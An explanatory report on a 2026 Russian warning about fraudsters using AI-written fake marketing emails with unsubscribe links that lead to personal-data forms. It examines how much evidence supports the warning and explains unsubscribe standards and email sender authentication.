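# Fake marketing emails made with AI in Russia and the warning of July 2026

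## How the fake unsubscribe scheme works

On 30 July 2026, the short RIA Novosti news item *Мошенники с помощью ИИ имитируют рекламные рассылки крупных компаний* ("Fraudsters use AI to imitate the advertising mailings of large companies") reported a warning by Pyotr Shcherbachenko, an associate professor at the Financial University under the Government of the Russian Federation. He told the state news agency that fraudsters were sending Russians AI-generated advertising emails. Each email had a link for unsubscribing or reporting spam, which led to a form that collected personal data.

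The scheme is a form of phishing, which means tricking someone into giving up data or money or opening a harmful file, usually with a message that appears to come from a trusted sender. Most phishing messages look like something the recipient has to deal with, such as a bank alert or a fine. In this scheme, the emails look like unwanted marketing.

A marketing email is an advertisement that a company sends in bulk to customers or subscribers. It differs from spam, which is bulk mail sent without the recipient's consent. Yandex, which runs a large Russian mail service, considers a mailing honest only if the recipient explicitly agreed to it and confirmed the address, according to Yandex's *Sending a large number of messages*. Russian advertising law also requires consent. FAS's *Что делать, если вам поступают нежелательные звонки или СМС-реклама?* (2021), a leaflet from the federal antimonopoly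 service about calls and text messages, quotes the article that forbids advertising over telecommunications networks without the subscriber's prior consent. The article's wording is broader than calls and text messages. People forget what they agreed to, so an unexpected email from a big shop looks like the result of a box ticked at a checkout two years ago, and few people would find it alarming.

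Shcherbachenko did not name a particular AI system. The most likely candidate is a large language model, which is trained on text and can write fluent messages in a requested style.

### What a real unsubscribe link does

The scheme depends on people not knowing what unsubscribing normally involves, and the normal procedure is messier than it should be.

Most people know the unsubscribe link in the body of an email, usually in small print at the bottom. An email can also include a web or email address for unsubscribing in its headers, the lines of technical information that mail programs mostly hide. Neufeld and Baer (1998), in *The Use of URLs as Meta-Syntax for Core Mail List Commands*, defined a header for this called List-Unsubscribe. They wanted mail programs to read it and show their own button or menu item, so that people would not have to learn each list's commands. One list program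 of the time, for example, required both a first and last name if the user supplied either.

The header ran into trouble with spam filters. Filters often open every link in a message to check whether it leads somewhere harmful, and a company's server cannot distinguish a filter's visit from a person's. If opening the link were enough to unsubscribe, filters would keep removing people who wanted to stay. Companies therefore made the link open a web page with a confirmation button, which a filter would not press. The email engineer John Levine wrote in CircleID's *One-Click Unsubscription* (2017) that the page may also ask which address to remove, and that some pages make "incomprehensible demands". So honest companies spent years teaching their customers that "unsubscribe" leads to a web page with something to fill in or press. Levine even gave the fraud as a reason for filters to check links,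 using the hypothetical example of dull spam with a fake unsubscribe link to a malware site.

The fix was RFC 8058, a standard that Levine and Herkula (2017) set out in *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that maintains the internet's technical rules. It relies on the difference between a GET request, which fetches a page and is the kind filters send, and a POST request, which submits something, such as a form. The company adds a second header to show that it accepts one-click requests. When the recipient presses the mail program's own unsubscribe button, the mail service sends the company's server a POST request containing only a fixed phrase. The server then takes the address off the list without showing the recipient a web page.

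The unsubscribe link already contains the information the server needs to remove the right person. Levine and Herkula require the link to identify both the recipient and the list, and they recommend including a code that outsiders would find hard to forge. They note that the standard "has no way to ask the user" which address to remove, but the company doesn't need to ask because it has just sent an email to that address.

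Anyone with access to a marketing email can use it to unsubscribe the recipient. Levine and Herkula accepted this risk in their standard, noting that it typically existed before the standard too. The harm is that somebody misses some adverts. Asking for a passport or phone number as proof of identity would not prevent this if a shop has only an email address on file, because it has nothing to compare the number with. A bank card number is used for payments, and unsubscribing doesn't require one.

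A long unsubscribe form would also cost an honest advertiser money. Recipients who cannot easily leave a list mark the emails as junk instead, and mail services then deliver less of the advertiser's mail to the inbox.

The large mail services have since made good practice mandatory. Since February 2024, Google has set rules for anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, and its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* lists one-click unsubscribing among them for marketing mail. Yandex requires the List-Unsubscribe header and forbids making people register, log in or recover a password to unsubscribe. American law is stricter about data. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, a company may not require any personally identifying information beyond an email address before it honours an opt-out, or any step beyond sending a reply email or visiting a single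 web page. That law does not govern a Russian retailer's mailings to Russians, but it shows that a company needs no more than an email address to unsubscribe someone.

None of these signs is conclusive. Gmail shows its own unsubscribe button only for messages that pass Google's automated checks, so the button is a decent sign that an email is legitimate. A missing button is only weak evidence of fraud, since Google does not automatically reject marketing mail that lacks the one-click header. Companies that include the header may also put a second link in the body that opens a page of mailing preferences, and according to Google's *Unsubscribe from an email*, the button for some senders reads "Go to website". An unsubscribe link that opens a web page is therefore not proof of fraud. A legitimate page can even ask for an email address, but fields for phone, passport or card details indicate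 a fake.

### The trick, step by step

The details of this example are invented, including the customer, Irina, and Zontograd, a national chain of umbrella and raincoat shops. The steps follow Shcherbachenko's account and that of Artem Sheikin, a member of the upper house of the Russian parliament who had described the same trick earlier in July.

Irina receives an email that looks like Zontograd's advertising. It has the chain's logo and colours, a few products and a discount that ends on Sunday. It contains no urgent request. At the bottom is a notice, which Sheikin called standard, that recipients can press a button or follow a link if they do not want such messages. Neither man explained how the fraudsters got her address.

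Irina does not want a raincoat, does not remember signing up, and is annoyed. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Мошенники придумали новую схему с кнопкой "отписаться от рассылки"* (2026), Sheikin considered the victim's irritation, rather than fear, the scheme's main device. That seems right, and it makes the usual phishing warnings less useful. People have learned to distrust messages that frighten them or promise them a prize. Irina thinks this email is spam, so following the unsubscribe link feels like the sceptical thing to do. She doesn't suspect that it is phishing made to look like spam.

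The recipient clicks the unsubscribe link in the body of the email, which opens a page on a site the fraudsters control. Vesti.ru's *Мошенники маскируют свои ссылки под кнопку "отписаться от рассылки"* quotes Sheikin on the routine-sounding titles such a page may have, including "confirmation of unsubscription", "spam complaint" and a form for deleting an address from the database.

The "spam complaint" version makes no sense as a procedure. When Irina makes a real complaint, she presses the junk button in her mail program, which reports the message to her mail service. The service may pass the complaint on to the sender, but a recipient has little reason to complain to the sender directly. Few recipients think about it this way. Levine and Herkula note that operators of mail systems know their users don't clearly distinguish unsubscribing from reporting junk. A fraudster can therefore use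 either label.

On the page, Irina finds fields for her full name, phone number and email address. Shcherbachenko says there are sometimes also fields for passport and bank card details, with a polite explanation that the company needs them "for identification". Sheikin mentions only name, phone, email and "other information". The difference matters to the victim because card details may be worth money to the scammers the same day, while a name and phone number are useful for a later approach.

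When Irina fills in the form and presses the button, her answers go to the fraudsters' server. They don't need to install a program on her computer or break a password. She may not notice anything for weeks, because she doesn't expect anything to happen after she unsubscribes. Sheikin said the fraudsters could then use the data for more phishing, phone calls or attacks aimed specifically at her.

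If she had closed the page without going further, the damage would have been little, if any. Levine and Herkula acknowledged that an unsubscribe request strongly suggests to the sender that someone reads mail at that address. They added that senders have simpler ways to find out, such as including an image in the message and checking whether the recipient's mail program fetches it.

Sheikin said in Channel One's *«Жалоба на спам» от аферистов* (2026) that a real opt-out needs no passport data, phone number or other personal information. He advised deleting a doubtful email, marking it as spam or checking with the company through its official site. Shcherbachenko advised people never to follow links in suspicious emails, to leave personal data out of unsubscribe forms and to check the sender's address. If the emails look as natural as he says, however, recipients will not find them suspicious,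 and his advice about links will not help. Sheikin's rule is more practical because people can still apply it to the form after the email has fooled them.

The same idea works with other pretexts. *Сенатор Шейкин рассказал о схеме мошенников с «отключением платной подписки»* (Parlamentskaya Gazeta, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Sheikin described messages about a paid subscription that the recipient supposedly has, with a link to cancel it. The recipient is trying to avoid a charge rather than leave a mailing list, so this version relies partly on fear, which the July version did not.

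### What AI is supposed to add

Very little in those steps requires AI. Sheikin's account, as Vesti.ru quoted it, describes the email, the link and the form but does not mention AI. The trick is also older than the Russian warnings and is used outside Russia. *Click Here to Unsubscribe* (2025), a security alert from the University of California, San Francisco, described emails offering financial services that hid a malicious link behind the "unsubscribe" button. A month later, Davis (2025) reported in Entrepreneur an estimate from the security company DNSFilter that one in 644 clicks on unsubscribe links (about 0.16%) leads to a "potentially malicious" site. This gives at most a rough idea of how often the button is a trap, because "potentially" is vague and the figure does not separate data forms from malware or other dangers.

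Shcherbachenko told RIA Novosti that AI-written emails look very natural, that they imitate the style of real companies, and that fraudsters may even personalise them for a particular person. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

An email is easier to believe when its language sounds natural. For years people could spot much phishing by its clumsy grammar, but a large language model removes that clue at almost no cost. A fraudster with poor Russian gets a far better email, while a native speaker mostly saves time. AI also helps less here because marketing emails are short and their unsubscribe notice is a stock sentence that anyone can copy. The report discusses below whether AI-written phishing deceives more people, which experiments can test, and how much real phishing is AI-written, which has to be measured.

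AI adds little by imitating a company's style, because a fraudster can copy last week's real newsletter and change the link. A model with a few genuine newsletters to work from can write a new one with the same tone and the same sort of offers, but it won't be more convincing than a copy. AI would help more with variety. Yandex tells senders that it may lower their limits if its filter detects mass mailing of similar messages or templates, and a model can reword one offer a thousand times. This advantage is plausible, though Shcherbachenko did not mention it. AI-written text also doesn't disguise the sender's address, which he told people to check. Whether fraudsters can fake the address too depends on sender authentication, the technical checks on where a message came from. Security companies' reports on forged company mail are a better source on that than the wording of any email.

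Of the claims about these emails, personalisation would require the most from the fraudsters. Phishing written for one particular person, using facts about that person, is called spear phishing. A human used to have to research and write each message. A model can write them for thousands of people at once, but it still needs facts such as a name, a city or a recent order, which somebody has to get from a leak or from public profiles. A first name in the greeting is no sign of AI, because ordinary mailing software has inserted names from spreadsheets for decades. It is also odd for a personalised email to lead to a form with a field for the recipient's name, since fraudsters who can tailor the message already hold part of what the form collects. They may be using a partial record to get the missing passport or card details. Or most of these emails may not be personalised at all, which would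 fit Shcherbachenko's "or even". The experiments on spear phishing can show whether tailoring works on people, but not whether anyone in Russia sent a tailored fake newsletter, and Shcherbachenko gave no example of one.

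## What the public warnings said and what they rested on

Three men described the fake unsubscribe link to Russian news outlets in July 2026, and AI became more prominent with each account. Senator Artem Sheikin did not mention AI in the remarks the press quoted. Denis Nazarenko, who works for a security company, mentioned it when describing what phishing looks like now. When Pyotr Shcherbachenko spoke to RIA Novosti on 30 July, AI was in the headline.

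### The senator's version

Sheikin spoke to the state news agency TASS on 5 July. Vesti.ru identified him as deputy chair of a council on the digital economy attached to the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament. His job is to make policy in this area, not to investigate fraud.

Sheikin claimed that fraudsters send what looks like ordinary advertising and hide a data form behind the unsubscribe button. RT, the state broadcaster, also reported that he considered corporate mail especially vulnerable, because an attack on several employees can reveal work contacts and job titles. This is plausible, since names and numbers from ten people in the same office would give a fraudster the start of a staff directory.

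Vesti.ru, RT, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Lenta.ru and Channel One all quoted the TASS conversation. None of them printed a sample email, named an imitated company, gave a number of victims or reported how Sheikin had learned of the scheme. RT illustrated its page with an image it labelled as AI-generated.

The story still spread quickly. The magazine Profile and a regional news agency in Pskov ran it the same day, and RIA Dagestan followed shortly after noon on 6 July. The national outlets were all repeating one conversation, but a reader who saw the warning in five places could easily have counted five confirmations. Some of the wording also became stronger as the story spread. Lenta.ru opened by attributing to Sheikin the claim that fraudsters had recently begun "actively" using the scheme, but nothing in his quoted words supports that claim about frequency.

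On 8 July Kim described the same trick in a Moldovan article, *Scammers Exploit the 'Unsubscribe' Button in New Email Phishing Scam*, and credited Proofpoint, an American email security company. But Kim's description matches Sheikin's almost point for point. Both mention the standard notice at the bottom, the confirmation page, the fields for name, phone, email and "other information", the particular danger to companies and the irritated recipient. That is a lot of overlap for two people looking at different emails. Perhaps both drew on an older security bulletin, or perhaps Kim combined Proofpoint's warning with the Russian news. The scheme may be real in either case, but the Moldovan article is weak independent evidence of it.

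On the same day, the Russian weekly Argumenty i Fakty reported a warning from experts that fraudsters "may" use fake unsubscribe buttons to draw people into a conversation. This is more tentative than Sheikin's warning and describes a different aim from getting people to complete a form.

### The security company's version

Nazarenko made his statement in the online newspaper Gazeta.ru on 9 July, and the business news agency Prime retold it at some length. He is head of technical sales support at UDV Group, a Russian developer of cybersecurity products. His account of the scheme is broader than the senator's. He said some of the false links lead to pages that collect personal data, while others spread malicious software or ask for the login and password to a work account. Sometimes, he said, the fraudsters only want to check that somebody uses the address. He said following the link isn't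 always dangerous in itself, but the risk rises when the person enters a password or downloads a file. He advised people to check the sender's address and the link's domain, and to close the page if they had doubts.

Nazarenko said that such emails had become better visually and that, since AI came into wide use, phishing messages less often looked like crude forgeries with obvious mistakes, odd layout and unnatural text. This is reasonable as a general observation, but it doesn't show that AI wrote any particular email, and he did not claim to have traced one to a language model.

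He immediately qualified this, saying that signs of forgery remain because a convincing email may still get the recipient's city or company wrong, or mention a service the person never used. The fraudsters he had in mind were therefore guessing about the recipient or working from poor data. That fits badly with the AI-personalised newsletters that RIA Novosti described three weeks later.

RT's retelling on the evening of 9 July turned a side remark into the headline, which said that AI had made phishing emails more believable. RT quoted the sentence about crude forgeries but left out the one about remaining mistakes, which qualified it.

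UDV Group itself was more careful. According to CNews' *UDV Group* (2026), the company's representatives said on 13 July that the scheme had not yet become a mass trend, although it already looked like a new wave of phishing. This may be the most useful statement in the July coverage, because a company that sells protection against phishing has a commercial reason to exaggerate the threat. It is also hard to reconcile with Lenta.ru's use of the word "actively" eight days earlier. The company gave no figure, though, so "not a mass trend" could mean anything from a dozen emails to many thousands.

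### The warning of 30 July

RIA Novosti gave Shcherbachenko's academic post but not his field, and did not say whether he had examined the emails, heard from victims or read about the scheme. He stated as fact that the attackers "generate emails with the help of AI" and said this makes the emails look very natural.

Much of what Shcherbachenko described was already public. Sheikin had listed both pretexts, unsubscribing and complaining about spam, among the page titles, and the name, phone number and email address among the fields. He had also mentioned passport data, as something a genuine opt-out never requires. Nazarenko had linked these emails to AI in remarks carried by Prime, which belongs to the same state media group as RIA Novosti. Shcherbachenko added the bank card details, the polite tone of the form, the personalisation and the unqualified statement that AI writes the emails.

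The published text is not enough to tell whether he saw the emails himself or relied on news reports from earlier in the month. Nearly all of the rest of what he said could have come from those reports, but it would be unfair to conclude that he copied it, because anyone who had seen the emails would describe the same buttons and fields.

Sostav, a trade site for the advertising industry, published its own version at 09:30, a little over two hours after RIA Novosti. It cited RIA Novosti and added no second expert and no comment from an imitated company, although its readers include people who send real marketing emails. It also said that fraudsters had "begun" to use AI in this way and that the scheme was new, neither of which RIA Novosti had written. The article ended with an estimate by the security company InfoWatch that hackers and fraudsters stole more than 4.5 billion records of personal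 data in Russia from 2023 to 2025. That figure is about leaks and doesn't show how many people received a fake newsletter, but its place at the end of the story makes it easy to mistake for a measure of the scheme.

### The missing evidence

RIA Novosti's item includes no sample email, names no company, gives no count of victims and cites no police case. It also gives no reason for attributing the text to AI. The accompanying image is an archive photograph of a mobile phone receiving a call from an unknown number.

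Short news items often leave out such evidence, but other warnings from the same year included some. A week earlier, on 23 July, Kaspersky (2026), a Russian security company, warned of counterfeit websites that imitated telecom operators and collected phone numbers, personal details or bank information. It published several examples of the fake pages, so readers could judge for themselves. In January, police in St Petersburg warned of messages offering a supposedly updated version of WhatsApp, and www1.ru's *The Ministry of Internal Affairs warns about the risks of fraud* (2026) reported that officers had registered several thousand attempts since the start of the year. The figure is rough, but it comes from police, whose job includes recording such attempts.

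Each missing item would have answered something different:

- A named company could say whether its customers had complained, and whether the offer in the email was its own.
- A sample with full headers would show which server sent the message and whether it passed sender authentication.
- A count, even a poor one, would separate a handful of emails from a campaign.
- A police case might turn up the fraudsters' own tools and chats, which is probably the best way to learn whether they used a language model.

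The last of these matters most for the AI claim. An email could look "very natural" because a model wrote it, because a fluent human wrote it or because a fraudster copied a genuine newsletter. If Shcherbachenko inferred the use of AI from how natural the emails looked, his argument is circular, since he also gave AI as the reason they look natural. He may have had better grounds, such as information from a contact at a bank or a mail provider, but RIA Novosti's readers had no way to know.

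Bank of Russia's *Fashionable investments and easy loans* (2026), published on 27 August, is about fraudsters' tricks in the first half of the year. Its count of 2,900 covers projects with signs of illegal activity, including Ponzi schemes. Using unsubscribe buttons to lead people to data forms is a different offence, so the count does not show whether it became more or less common.

### What "new scheme" means

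Rossiyskaya Gazeta, RT and Lenta.ru all called the false unsubscribe button a new scheme on 5 July. Sostav also called it new on 30 July, after the Russian press had been writing about it for 25 days.

The trick was at least a year old by then, since the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), had warned of it in 2025, and Levine had imagined it in 2017. Popular Science's *That ‘unsubscribe’ button may be a scam* and eSecurity Planet's *Think Before You Click* give similar warnings. ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, repeated DNSFilter's estimate of how often unsubscribe links are dangerous from The Wall Street Journal but dropped the word "potentially", so it reported that every 644th click led to a malicious site. Outside Russia, too, claims become more certain as outlets repeat them. This can happen without anyone making a false statement, because one outlet leaves out a cautious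 word and the next has no reason to restore it.

"New" therefore can't mean newly invented. It might mean new to Russia, newly noticed by the speaker, or not previously reported by the outlet. UDV Group's phrase "new wave" is better because it can describe renewed use of an old trick.

Two of Sheikin's later warnings show how loosely the word is used. On 13 September he told RIA Novosti about a fraud that starts with a paper letter asking the recipient to correct a tax return, followed by an email with a link to a fake tax service website. He called it "one of the new possible scenarios". RT quoted that phrase but opened its report by saying that fraudsters had begun to use a new scheme, so it presented a forecast, perhaps a useful one, as something that was already happening.

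In November Sheikin described the false link for cancelling a paid subscription. According to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, victims who follow the link get a message that their account on Gosuslugi, the state services portal, has been hacked and that they must urgently contact "support". The number belongs to a fraudulent call centre, whose staff gain the victim's trust and take the money. Sheikin spoke of "proven methods", which fits well because the false link is a variation on the button from July and the rest is ordinary telephone fraud.

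Such warnings are also so frequent that calling a scheme "new" does little more than distinguish the latest warning from earlier ones. Lenta.ru reported that Ivan Solovyov, who heads an anti-fraud project, had warned the day before Sheikin's July statement about messages that accused people of breaking noise rules and contained a dangerous link. RIA Novosti's 30 July item linked to a story it had published six hours earlier about a "new scheme" aimed at Russians returning from abroad. Vesti.ru's July page listed eight more fraud stories from between 30 March and 31 May.

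The demand for public warnings has a political side. Kolomychenko (2026), in *Russia's Cyberfraud Epidemic Is Now a Political Issue*, argued that the government had promoted domestic digital services and tightened online restrictions in the name of security, but had left people exposed to data leaks and fraud. If that is right, a senator has good reason to be seen warning the public. The number of Sheikin's warnings is therefore a poor guide to the number of frauds, though this is no evidence that the warnings are wrong.

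### Old fraud, faster

Some specialists made a smaller claim about AI and phishing in 2026 than the July headlines did. In RT на русском's *IT-эксперт Власов* (2026), the IT expert Alexei Vlasov said that AI had let fraudsters gather data on employees faster, imitate work correspondence and widen their phishing campaigns, but had not produced fundamentally different kinds of cyberattack. Fraudsters study a company and its projects so that a request looks routine. He advised confirming payments, changed bank details and requests for access through a separate channel.

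Vlasov was talking about business correspondence, where naming a current project makes a request far more convincing. A fake newsletter requires much less knowledge of the target, since the fraudster can copy a real one. The faster research he described therefore probably helps less in the unsubscribe scheme than in the fraud he had in mind, though being able to run wider campaigns would still help.

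Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American organisation that trains journalists in digital security, expressed a similar view but put more emphasis on the danger. It saw growing signs that attackers use AI in a significant proportion of phishing and that AI can make the attacks more effective, but said the core defences against email phishing still apply.

None of this contradicts Shcherbachenko, who never said that AI had created a new type of fraud, but it does conflict with the impression that headlines about AI leave. Vlasov, too, is an expert commenting to a newspaper, and in RT's report he offered no more data than the others. His view is easier to accept in this case because no step of the scheme, as Sheikin described it, needs AI. AI could still do harm here, because a fraud that becomes cheaper to run can reach more people without changing in kind. Finding out whether this one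 has would require counting the people it reached.

### How far to trust the statements

An expert's statement can explain how a trick works, and readers can check the explanation against what they know about unsubscribing. It can also be some evidence that the trick exists. It is easy to believe that Russians have received emails of this kind, since the trick costs little, UCSF had described real cases abroad, and a company with an interest in exaggerating the threat chose not to.

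The July warnings give almost no indication of how many such emails reached Russian inboxes, partly because sources and news outlets had incentives to speak about the subject regardless of scale. Even if only a few dozen emails had arrived, TASS would still have had a senator willing to talk, Gazeta.ru would still have found a specialist at a security company, and RIA Novosti would still have had space for a short item at seven in the morning. The coverage might have looked much the same if there had been millions.

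The claim that AI was used has even less support. Only Shcherbachenko made it outright about these emails, and he gave no grounds for it. It may well be correct, since language models are cheap and fraudsters have no reason to avoid them, but anyone could have reasoned that way without seeing the emails. A saved email with its headers intact would add more than another expert's opinion, although it would show where the email came from more readily than who or what wrote it.

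## Security companies' reports on forged company mail

Security companies have the emails themselves, which the July warnings lacked. Their filters handle customers' mail, so analysts can open a suspicious message, read its headers and see which server sent it. Their reports from 2025 and 2026 describe several ways to make a false email look as though it came from a real company. Most of these methods involve the sender's address rather than the wording.

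### How a mail service checks the sender

Spoofing means sending an email whose "From" line shows an address the sender does not control. An email has two sender addresses, like a paper letter with one address on the envelope and another on the letterhead. Mail servers use the envelope address, mostly to return messages they cannot deliver, while the recipient sees the address in the "From" line. The two need not match, and the original design of email lets anyone write anything in either.

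Sender authentication is a set of three checks against forged mail. All three use records that a domain's owner publishes in the domain name system, the internet's public directory, where any mail service can look them up.

Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving service checks whether the connecting server is on that list. The check uses the domain in the envelope address, which the recipient normally never sees, so an email can pass SPF for one domain and show a different one in the "From" line.

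With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs the message with a secret key, and the receiving service checks the signature against a public key that the signing domain has published. A pass proves that someone with access to that domain's secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. Here too, the signing domain can differ from the one the recipient sees.

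DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes that gap. The receiving service checks whether at least one of SPF and DKIM passed for a domain that matches the visible address. A pass proves that the message came through a channel the visible domain's owner had authorised, but not that the owner is honest or is the company the recipient has in mind.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, describes SPF and DKIM as ensuring that emails come from an authorised sender. This is a fair short description, but it matters who authorised the sender.

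DMARC also lets the domain's owner publish a policy for messages that fail its checks. The owner can choose "reject" to ask other mail services to refuse these messages, or "quarantine" to ask them to put the messages in the junk folder. "None" means the owner requests no action, although a mail service may still junk the messages.

Microsoft published header lines from emails that spoofed organisations' own domains, which show the difference the DMARC setting makes. In two examples, SPF and DMARC failed and there was no DKIM signature, so the receiving system quarantined one message and rejected the other. Another message also failed SPF and had no DKIM signature, but the DMARC setting was "none", which Microsoft called "a permissive mode that does not protect against spoofed messages", and the message reached the inbox. It posed as a conversation between the company's chief executive and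 someone demanding payment, with a fake invoice for $9,860.

A strict policy also needs a receiving service that enforces it, so forged mail can reach other people's inboxes even when the company it imitates has set up its own domain correctly. Some of Microsoft's customers route incoming mail through another company's filter or their own server first. If they set up that connection badly, Microsoft's service can't reliably identify the sender and may deliver an email that failed the checks. Microsoft has seen more attackers exploit this since May 2025.

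### Three fake newsletters from one shop

Suppose Zontograd, the invented chain of umbrella shops, sends its real newsletter from the domain "zontograd". It publishes its list of servers, signs its mail and asks other services to reject anything that fails DMARC. Three fraudsters each send Irina a fake newsletter, and her mail service applies the checks properly.

| Method | Domain Irina sees | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
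|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofed address | zontograd | Fails, or passes only for another domain | No valid Zontograd signature | Fails |
| Lookalike domain | zontograd-sale | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Hijacked mailing service | zontograd | Passes | Passes | Passes |

In the spoofed-address case, the fraudster puts Zontograd's real address in the sender line but has no access to its servers or signing key. Irina's mail service rejects the email. If Zontograd had left its policy at "none", the email might have arrived, and Irina would have seen Zontograd's real address.

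Email from a lookalike domain gets through because the fraudster owns the domain. Anyone who registers "zontograd-sale" can publish valid records for it, and email sent from it then correctly passes all the checks. None of them tests whether the name resembles a shop's. Irina could catch the fraud by reading the sender's address if she knows the shop's real one. Real companies make this harder when they send promotions from a domain their customers have never seen.

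The worst case is a hijacked mailing service. Many companies pay such a service to send their newsletters and authorise it to use their domain. A fraudster who gets into Zontograd's account can use that permission, so the forged email passes the checks and comes from the right address. The account may also contain the subscriber list. That would explain how the fraudsters got Irina's address, which Sheikin and Shcherbachenko did not explain, and she might remember signing up.

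Fraudsters can also send the email from an unrelated firm's hijacked account. The email then passes the checks for that firm's domain, and "Zontograd" appears only in the display name, the words next to the address. Many phone mail apps show little else about the sender until the reader taps the name.

In all these versions, the personal data form must be on a web page, so checking where the link leads is more useful than checking the sender. A request for a passport number remains just as suspicious.

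### A spoofing service on sale

The Russian report closest to the 30 July warning came out on 14 July, when the Russian security company BI.ZONE told the newspaper Izvestia about a new platform for mass phishing. The platform puts the real addresses of large organisations in the sender line. Izvestia reported in *В даркнете продают инструмент для фишинга от лица крупных компаний* (2026) that the platform was being sold on the darknet, which can only be reached with special software. According to CNews, which published BI.ZONE's own statement that morning, the platform was advertised in shadow channels on the messaging app Telegram.

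According to RIA Novosti, Oleg Skulkin of BI.ZONE said that even very vigilant users could not tell these emails from genuine ones by themselves, because the emails use the real domains of well-known companies and the attackers automatically collect images to make the design as faithful as possible.

If the platform works as advertised, he is right that Irina can't spot the forgery by looking at the address, because the address is correct. Her mail service can spot it, but whether it does depends on the settings described above. Izvestia named DKIM and SPF as the protections that the platform gets round, while RIA Novosti quoted the newspaper as saying that the messages can avoid "some" of the standard checks. Getting round SPF and DKIM is less impressive than it sounds, because neither compares its result with the visible address. A strict DMARC policy is harder to get round if the mail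 service enforces it. The platform therefore probably threatens mainly companies that have not published such a policy, though a weakness in how some mail services apply the checks would put more companies at risk.

The adverts are limited evidence about the platform, because they show only that someone is offering a tool, and criminals who sell to other criminals have an incentive to exaggerate. Izvestia reported that attackers had already used the platform to pose as banks and steal money from exchanges, which is a different kind of fraud from sending shoppers fake newsletters. RIA Novosti gave no number of messages or victims.

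RIA Novosti's article also attributes nothing to AI. Collecting images automatically is an ordinary programming task that price comparison sites do routinely. The page mentions AI only to credit the agency's own tool with the short summary at the top.

When the same agency reported the warning on 30 July, it passed on Shcherbachenko's advice to check the sender's address, although it had reported in mid-July that attackers could make an email show the genuine one. The advice still works against lookalike domains, but a reader who follows it and finds the right address may trust a spoofed email more as a result.

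### Mail that passes every check

Kaspersky described the hijacked-service method in more detail than BI.ZONE described the spoofing platform. *“Legitimate” phishing*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes attackers who sent mail through Amazon Simple Email Service (SES), which companies rent to send newsletters, notifications and password resets. The attackers mostly got in with access keys that developers had accidentally left in public code or badly protected storage. The messages passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks.

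One of the most common themes early in 2026 was a fake notice from an electronic signature service such as Docusign. A link to review a document led to a sign-in form, hosted on an Amazon domain, that sent the victim's login details to the attackers. Kaspersky showed the email, its headers and the form. In another case, attackers invented a conversation between an employee and a supplier and sent it to the finance department with a request for urgent payment. The attached PDFs contained only payment details and supporting documents, so filters had no malicious link to detect.

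The checks worked correctly, because the account had permission to send the emails. Some coverage misleadingly said that the emails "bypass" the checks. Datadog notes that Amazon SES doesn't authenticate mail by default and that the account holder has to set it up. The phishing presumably passed because the rightful owners of the accounts had set up authentication, as is good practice.

A pass also doesn't mean that Docusign authorised anything. A stolen key gives access to one customer's account and the domains that customer uses. Kaspersky did not report a break-in at Docusign. A careful recipient could probably have noticed that the sender's domain had nothing to do with electronic signatures. In a press release of 11 May, Kaspersky (2026) nevertheless advised people not to trust an email based only on the sender's name or domain. This is better advice than telling them to check the address,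 because it also covers emails sent from the right address.

Mail services can't easily stop this by blocking Amazon's servers, because that would also block every honest company that uses them. TechRadar's *Experts claim Amazon's Simple Email Service is being abused* reported that Amazon's cloud division was not worried about the matter. Amazon has a point, because the keys leaked from its customers' files and not from its own systems, but that doesn't protect the people who receive the emails.

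The size of the problem is unclear. Securelist reported an "uptick" in January 2026 and a fairly steady level for the rest of the first quarter, but gave no count. Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, later described the same news as "a significant rise" in *Hackers increasingly abuse Amazon SES services to deliver phishing emails* (2026). ThaiCERT also reported fake invoices for as much as $199,000, which targeted finance departments rather than people trying to unsubscribe from marketing emails.

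In February, Kaspersky (2026) described a related trick that requires no stolen keys: phishing through Google Tasks, a to-do list program. Attackers seeking company logins sent employees genuine Google notifications, from Google's own domain, with the subject "You have a new task". Roman Dedenok, an anti-spam expert at Kaspersky, considered the abuse of Amazon SES a more advanced stage of the same trend. An attacker with an Amazon key can design the entire message, whereas one using Google's notifications has to keep to Google's format.

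The case most like a hijacked newsletter is American. Silent Push's *PoisonSeed Campaign Targets CRM and Bulk Email Providers* describes a group that targeted companies' accounts at mailing services. In March 2025 attackers got into an account at the mailing service SendGrid belonging to Akamai, a large internet infrastructure company, and used it to send emails themed around the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The sender line showed an Akamai address that Silent Push believed to be real. This kind of email supplies a recovery phrase for a cryptocurrency wallet rather than asking for data. The attackers already know the phrase, so they can empty the wallet once the victim moves money into it.

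The group also tried to obtain email lists, which would give it the addresses of customers who expect to hear from a particular company. Nothing in the Akamai case points to Russia, but it shows that fraudsters have taken over systems used to send real marketing email, and a similar scheme in Russia is easy to imagine.

### The Zoom and Docusign notices

In September 2026 Kaspersky reported a campaign that reached Russia and other countries. CNews' *Злоумышленники пытаются украсть учетные данные через поддельные уведомления от Zoom и Docusign* (2026) described two waves of fake notices from Zoom, the video-call service, and Docusign, sent to corporate addresses. The attackers wanted logins, personal data and, in some cases, bank card details, which is close to what Shcherbachenko said the unsubscribe forms asked for. Unusually, Kaspersky gave a figure, which Gadgets Magazine's *Kaspersky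 flags phishing campaign impersonating Zoom and Docusign* (2026) reported as more than 1,000 emails as of 11 September.

A thousand emails across several regions is a small campaign. Check Point, another security company, counted over 40,000 fake SharePoint, Docusign and other e-signing emails sent to more than 6,000 organisations in two weeks, according to Hackread's *40K Phishing Emails Target 6K Firms with SharePoint, DocuSign Lures*. In October 2025 alone, Microsoft blocked more than 13 million emails that it linked to Tycoon2FA, a ready-made phishing service that criminals rent.

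These figures can't reliably rank the campaigns, because each company counts what its own products catch. Kaspersky's figure of 1,000 is a minimum for all the affected countries, with no separate count for Russia. Still, Kaspersky thought a campaign of about a thousand emails was worth announcing, so a published warning doesn't necessarily mean that a scheme is widespread.

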